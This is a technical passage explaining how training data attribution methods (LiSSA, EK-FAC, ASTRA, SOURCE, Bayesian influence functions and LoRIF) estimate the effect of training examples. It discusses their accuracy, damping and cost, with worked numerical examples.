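When ν is five times τ, this is only 0.20. Averaging 25 retraining runs for each removed example raises it to 0.71, and averaging 100 raises it to 0.89. Selecting examples with large predicted effects also raises it, because τ is then larger. The ImageNet correlations below 0.15 could therefore come from a bad estimate, a noisy target or both.

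Accurately measuring the effect of removing one example can take tens of thousands of training runs. Suppose the test loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing an example raises the average loss by 0.001. Reducing the standard error to half that effect would take 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it. Using the same seeds for both sets can lower this number. If the paired losses had a correlation of 0.9, 2,000 pairs would be enough, but this advantage disappears if the paired runs drift apart after the first few epochs.

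Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of examples instead, which makes the effect larger compared with the noise but also makes the linear approximation less accurate. In their preliminary tests on a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST, the correlations for different group sizes were only between 0.01 and 0.21.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats the result of training as a probability distribution over models, rather than a single model, and studies how that distribution changes when the data change. It also derives influence functions as a limit of differentiating through the training steps, without assuming that the loss is convex. On this view, a mismatch with one retrained network does not by itself mean the estimate failed, because the estimate describes many possible runs.

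The average over runs can differ greatly from the result of a typical run. Suppose the loss on a test example is 0.1 in 90% of runs and 2 in the other 10%, and removing a training example raises the share of runs with a loss of 2 to 20%. The average loss rises from 0.29 to 0.48, but most runs still end with a loss of 0.1. The average describes the training procedure, so it is useful to someone choosing data for future models, but it may not describe well the particular model that someone else is investigating.

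## Whether a more accurate solution gives a better prediction

In the tests so far, solver error looked like a small problem for neural networks. Bae and colleagues found it far smaller than the gaps from warm starts, damping and unfinished training. Basu and colleagues found little difference between using LiSSA and an exact inverse. But discarding the flat directions, which CG and LiSSA reach last, clearly lowered the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

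A test of whether running a solver for longer improves its predictions must change only the solver and compare the predictions with the results of retraining. Leave-one-out retraining is too noisy for this in most neural networks, so recent tests remove many examples at once.

### The linear datamodeling score

Computing the LDS for one test example takes four steps:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, usually with half the examples in each.
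2. Retrain the model on every subset with several random seeds, and average the output on the test example over the seeds. For a classifier, the output is often the margin by which the model favours the correct class.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the estimated effects of the examples it contains.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the M predicted and M actual outputs.

The reported score is usually an average over many test examples. An LDS of 1 means the estimate ranks the subsets perfectly, and 0 means it gives no information about their order.

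Random subsets give a stronger signal than single removals because they differ in thousands of examples. Suppose the effects of single examples add up and have a standard deviation of τ. The total effect across random halves of the data then has a standard deviation of about τ√n/2, or 39τ for 6,144 examples. If the variation between seeds is 5τ, a perfect estimate has an expected correlation with the measured effects of 0.20 for single removals and 0.99 for random halves.

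The LDS can still give information about single examples. If their effects added up exactly and training had no randomness, the ordinary correlation across many random halves would equal the correlation between the predicted and true effects of single examples. But effects do not always add up. Suppose two identical documents state a fact, and the model needs only one of them to learn it. Removing just one from the full data changes nothing. In a random half of the data, the other copy is missing about half the time, so including a document has on average half the effect of learning the fact.

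The LDS therefore measures an example's average effect when much of the other data is missing. This average can differ from the example's leave-one-out effect. Each prediction is a sum of estimated effects, so badly overestimating one example's effect can lower the score even if the other estimates are good.

### LiSSA and the PBRF on ImageNet

Klochkov and Liu checked their LiSSA settings against the PBRF, the retraining target that penalises changes in the parameters and in the other predictions. They randomly chose 25 training images and 500 test images from ImageNet. For each training image, they ran LiSSA once each on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, then multiplied each solution by the gradients of the 500 test images. They computed the PBRF by fine-tuning the network with stochastic gradient descent, using the same batch size, step size and number of steps as LiSSA.

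Klochkov and Liu found that the LiSSA values closely matched the PBRF values for some training images. For others, both values were indistinguishable from zero. For the rest, both were large but did not match. Klochkov and Liu suggest that in these cases fine-tuning had moved the network too far for the quadratic approximation to hold.

That explanation seems unlikely because the quadratic approximation should improve as the training image's weight shrinks, and they used a weight of only 10⁻⁸. Removing an image from ImageNet corresponds to a weight about 78 times larger. Another possible cause is sampling error that grows from step to step, especially for ResNet-50, whose published batch size is far smaller than their own rule requires.

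The close matches could occur even if LiSSA had not converged. As long as the network's outputs stay nearly linear in the parameters, fine-tuning on the PBRF objective follows the LiSSA recursion, apart from a constant factor and the choice of batches. After the same number of steps, both therefore fall short of their converged solutions by the same fraction in flat directions. The experiment tests whether the linear approximation holds during those steps. It doesn't test whether more steps would improve the prediction, and it doesn't include ordinary retraining.

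### EK-FAC: a matrix that needs no iterative solver

EK-FAC avoids the iteration by replacing the Gauss-Newton Hessian G with one that a computer can invert directly. It treats each layer separately. Suppose a layer multiplies its input activations a by a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient with respect to W is the outer product gaᵀ, which contains the product of each entry of g with each entry of a.

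For the usual losses, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions, the layer's part of G is the average of

(aaᵀ) ⊗ (ggᵀ),

where ⊗, the Kronecker product, multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. An older method, K-FAC, replaces this average of products with a product of averages, A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S the average of ggᵀ. This would be exact if the activations and output gradients were independent.

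A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of G has 10¹² entries, while A and S have only a million each. The eigenvectors of A ⊗ S are the Kronecker products of the eigenvectors of A and S, so decomposing the two smaller matrices is enough to find them.

K-FAC also takes its eigenvalues from A and S. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but remeasures the curvature along each one as the average squared component of the gradients in that direction. To solve the damped system for a vector v, it rotates v into the eigenvector basis, divides each component by the measured curvature plus λ, and rotates the result back. EK-FAC fits A, S and the eigenvalues once per model, so each new test example needs only a few matrix multiplications.

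EK-FAC has an error that more computation does not remove. It still uses the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S, which are wrong if the activations and output gradients depend on each other. For convolutional layers, it also assumes that derivatives at different positions in the image are uncorrelated and that their statistics are the same everywhere. Finally, it ignores all curvature between layers.

The two-parameter network with output ab shows the effect of ignoring these links. At a = b = 1, every entry of G is 1, so G has eigenvalues 2 and 0. EK-FAC treats a and b as separate layers and keeps only the diagonal, so both eigenvalues of its approximation are 1. Every gradient in this network points along (1, 1). With λ = 0.01, the exact damped inverse multiplies vectors in that direction by 0.498 and EK-FAC multiplies them by 0.990, so EK-FAC's influence estimate is about twice as large as it should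 be.

Researchers first used EK-FAC for influence estimates in 2023 and compared it with LiSSA by correlating the estimates from each with the PBRF. They tested small fully connected networks, a ResNet-20 and a language model with 810 million parameters. In each test they estimated the influence of 500 training examples and averaged the correlations over several measurements. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, and both were more accurate than a plain product of gradients. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster when there were several test examples, because LiSSA has to be run again for each one.

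This result does not show that an exact solution has little benefit, because LiSSA is exact only in the limit of many steps, and the comparison would give much the same result if both methods had errors of similar size. The comparison also used the PBRF as the target, so it does not show how well either method predicts retraining.

### ASTRA: using EK-FAC to speed up LiSSA

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* combines the two methods in an algorithm called ASTRA. EK-FAC supplies a first answer and a preconditioner, and a LiSSA-type iteration then corrects the answer. Let P be the EK-FAC approximation to G. ASTRA works as follows:

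1. Fit P once for the model.
2. Start from the EK-FAC solution, u = (P + λ̃I)⁻¹v.
3. Draw a batch of training examples and compute the residual v − (G̃ + λI)u, where G̃ is the batch's Gauss-Newton Hessian.
4. Multiply the residual by (P + λ̃I)⁻¹ and by a step size η, and add the result to u.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few hundred times.

The algorithm has two damping terms. The first, λ, is part of the system being solved, (G + λI)u = v, so changing it changes the exact solution. The second, λ̃, is part of the preconditioner P and affects only how the iteration reaches that solution. The experiments used the same value for both. The average step is zero only when u solves the system, so errors in P slow the iteration but do not change the solution it approaches.

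In the two-parameter network with λ = λ̃ = 0.01 and v = (1, 1), ASTRA starts at 0.990 in both components. One full-data step with η = 0.5 brings both to 0.500, close to the exact 0.498. A component along (1, −1) would converge slowly, because the true curvature there is zero and EK-FAC estimates it as 1. After 200 such steps, 37% of the initial error would remain. ASTRA thus converges quickly where EK-FAC is roughly right, but not in flat directions that EK-FAC treats as curved.

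### What ASTRA's experiments found

The table shows the seven test settings. The last column gives the number of models trained to measure the LDS, with 10 to 100 seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data.

| Data | Model | Training examples | λ | ASTRA steps | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | fully connected | 896 | 0.0017 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Parkinsons | fully connected | 5,280 | 0.00091 | 200 | 10,000 |
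| MNIST | fully connected | 6,144 | 0.0052 | 200 | 5,000 |
| FashionMNIST | fully connected | 6,144 | 0.0052 | 200 | 5,000 |
| FashionMNIST, 30% random labels | fully connected, trained for 3 epochs | 6,144 | 0.10 | 200 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 3,072 | 0.014 | 200 | 5,000 |
| WikiText-2 | GPT-2, fine-tuned | 4,656 | 0.011 | 300 | 1,000 |

EK-FAC and ASTRA used the same trained models, layers and λ, so any difference in their scores comes from how they solve the linear system. ASTRA had the higher LDS in almost all settings. Its influence estimates scored around 0.5 in many of them, and often 0.6 when averaged over several models trained with different seeds. The largest gain was for the convolutional ResNet-9, where the averaged estimates scored 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions about convolutional layers, which may explain this gap.

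This is the most direct evidence that a more accurate solution can give a better prediction of retraining. But it comes from small data sets and from removing half the examples at once. An LDS of 0.6 also leaves much of the ranking unexplained.

On FashionMNIST, ASTRA's advantage became much clearer after averaging over several models. Random variation between training runs probably limited the score for a single model, so an accurate solution could not help much until averaging reduced that variation. EK-FAC gained less from averaging, which suggests that its errors are similar in every model and do not cancel.

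A separate test compared ASTRA with plain LiSSA-type iteration on four of the data sets, using one test example for each and the same λ for both methods. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, while the plain iteration progressed slowly. The plain iteration was also very sensitive to the step size. Its best step size was 1 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and Concrete, and 0.01 on CIFAR-10, whereas 0.01 worked for ASTRA on all four. The gap between the methods was larger in the experiment with λ = 0.0001, as expected with less damping.

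### More accurate does not mean converged

The published settings for the main experiments suggest that ASTRA did not always come close to convergence. On MNIST, the step size started at 0.1λ, or 0.00052, and halved every 50 steps. Momentum of 0.9 made the steps about ten times as effective, so the total step length over 200 steps was about 0.49. Removing 99% of an error takes a total step length of about 4.6 in a direction that EK-FAC gets nearly right.

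How much of an EK-FAC error these steps remove depends on the kind of error. The table leaves out sampling noise and is based on the assumption that the code follows the published update rule.

| EK-FAC's component | Error removed, MNIST | Error removed, ResNet-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the correct value | 22% | 6% |
| Twice the correct value | 62% | 23% |
| Ten times the correct value | 99% | 73% |

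ASTRA therefore corrects components that are far too large much faster than those that are too small. If these figures are right, the large gain for ResNet-9 came mostly from correcting the components that EK-FAC overestimated most, and a converged solution might score higher or lower. For GPT-2 the total step length was about 30, which is enough to converge except in directions where EK-FAC greatly overestimates the curvature.

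The extra computation was modest. On MNIST, 200 batches of 256 images are about eight passes through the training set for each test example. On WikiText-2, 300 batches of 16 sequences are about one pass. If 200 batches of 256 were also enough for a training set of a million images, those 51,200 images would be about 5% of a pass. Searching that whole set for influential examples already requires computing a gradient for every image, so the more accurate solution would add little to the total.

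### Differentiating through the training run

Some methods avoid the linear system by differentiating through the training steps, as Schioppa and colleagues did in their analysis. This involves no inverse, so it needs no damping term, and it does not assume that training reached a minimum. *Better Training Data Attribution* lists MAGIC, a 2025 method, among these methods. They all need a record of the training run as well as the final model, but they differ in how they approximate the derivative.

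SOURCE, another method in the family, shows how damping can return through an approximation. It divides training into a few segments, usually three, and treats the Gauss-Newton Hessian and the example's gradient as constant within each. If a segment has K steps with an average learning rate ρ, its contribution is close to a damped IHVP with

λ = 1/(ρK).

This is the same formula as for the hidden damping in a short LiSSA run, but here the value reflects how long the model trained. The λ in ASTRA's experiments also came from this formula. On MNIST, each segment had 640 steps, and the learning rate of 0.03 with momentum of 0.9 gave an effective learning rate of 0.3, so λ = 1/(0.3 × 640) = 0.0052. The noisy FashionMNIST model trained for only three epochs, which gives a larger λ of 0.10. For Concrete and Parkinsons, the same calculation gives values ten times those in the table, so anyone copying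 these two settings should check them first.

ASTRA can also improve SOURCE, because each of SOURCE's segments contains a damped IHVP. This takes one solve per segment for each test example, and it gave a higher LDS than the EK-FAC version in most settings. A more accurate solution can therefore help beyond ordinary influence functions. Another part of SOURCE describes how later training erases earlier effects, and the experiments gave no evidence that approximating this part more accurately helped.

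### Sampling the parameters instead of solving for them

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the inverse Hessian with random sampling. The method makes many small random changes to the trained parameters and records the loss on every training and test example after each change. If changes that raise the loss on a training example also tend to raise the loss on a test example, the training example probably helped the model on that test example.

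More precisely, they sample parameters θ with a probability density proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²),

where θₛ are the trained parameters. The estimated rise in test loss from removing z is the covariance between the loss on z and the test loss over these samples. The sampler takes ordinary minibatch gradient steps and adds random noise to each, so it needs no second derivatives.

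The method keeps a damping term, because γ penalises distance from the trained parameters. The density contains the summed loss, so γ corresponds to λ = γ/n for the mean loss. In the example with data 1, 2, 3 and 10 and a test point of 5, the covariance is 1.53 with γ = 0 and 0.76 with γ = 4. The corresponding influence estimates are 1.5 with λ = 0 and 0.75 with λ = 1. The small differences come from the curvature of the two losses, which the ordinary formula leaves out. The covariance is still a derivative with respect to the example's weight, so, like the influence estimate, it is much smaller than the true change of 4.

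Sampling replaces solver error with sampling error. With 1,000 independent samples, two unrelated losses have a correlation of about ±0.03 by chance, which could hide the small effects of most training examples. Kreer and colleagues also warn that the sampler may not cover the intended distribution in a neural network, and that there is no rigorous rule for choosing γ. Their LDS results were still stable over a wide range of settings.

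Kreer and colleagues report that their method matches the best influence-function approximations in retraining experiments and often outperforms them. On the image classifier Inception-v1, their method and EK-FAC gave similar or identical training images as the most influential. Their method also works with any differentiable layer, whereas EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional ones.

Which method takes less compute depends on the task. Scoring a million training examples for one test example would take a billion forward passes with 1,000 samples, while EK-FAC would need about a million gradients after fitting its matrices. Sampling is more attractive for a small set of candidate examples, or for measuring the influence of every token on every other token, since the same samples can be used for all the pairs.

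### Storing compressed gradients

When a user has many questions about the same model, recomputing the training gradients for each question can take longer than solving the linear system. Projection methods such as TRAK and LoGRA therefore store the projected gradients and reuse them.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compress the stored gradients further in *LoRIF*. They write each layer's projected gradient matrix as the product of two much thinner matrices. For a 192 by 768 projected gradient, the simplest version stores 960 numbers instead of 147,456. They also keep only the r sharpest directions of the curvature matrix, which they build from the training gradients.

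LoRIF keeps the damping term λ, which matters even more than usual. In a direction with curvature s that the method keeps, it multiplies the gradient by 1/(s + λ), as an exact inverse would. In every other direction, it sets the curvature to zero and multiplies the gradient by 1/λ. The result is 10% too large if the true curvature is λ/10, and twice what it should be if the true curvature is λ.

In tests on GPT-2 with the WikiText-103 data set, LoRIF's LDS came close to that of the full projected matrix even when r was far smaller than the number of dimensions. This is compatible with ASTRA's finding that flat directions are important, because LoRIF keeps the flat parts of the solution and only simplifies their curvature, while the ASTRA experiment removed them altogether. Together, the results suggest that an estimate needs the flat directions but not an exact value for any curvature well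 below λ.

For the same amount of storage, Li and colleagues got a higher LDS from gradients with more dimensions and rough compression than from gradients with fewer dimensions and more accurate compression. In one timing test with 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, LoGRA took 211 seconds and spent 96% of that time loading gradients. Compressing the gradients reduced the total to 11 seconds, and simplifying the curvature matrix reduced it to 7.

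On models with up to 70 billion parameters, LoRIF needed up to 20 times less storage than LoGRA and answered queries up to 20 times faster, with similar or better quality. A more accurate solver would not address the main bottleneck at this scale. It would also solve the system for only the projected gradients, so it could not recover information the projection had discarded.

### What practitioners use now

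EK-FAC is now a common choice for estimating influence in large models. Kreer and colleagues use it to represent the state of the art and found that its default settings worked well. The kronfluence package implements EK-FAC, and the ASTRA experiments also used this package. Methods that store projections, such as LoGRA and LoRIF, are better suited to repeated searches of large training sets because they avoid recomputing every training gradient.

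Plain iterative solvers are still used where models are small or have an unusual structure. IF-CPS (2026) uses the LiSSA series for control systems, and libraries such as torch-influence and curvlinops include CG. CG suits small models, where a full pass through the data takes little compute. For large networks, LiSSA is the more common iterative solver, as *Better Training Data Attribution* notes.

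Klochkov and Liu propose LiSSA, with the right settings, as a baseline for checking faster approximations, not necessarily as the main method. A user could run EK-FAC on every test example, run a slower solver on a few of them with the same matrix and λ, and compare the rankings. If the rankings differ, ASTRA can continue from the EK-FAC solutions the user already has.
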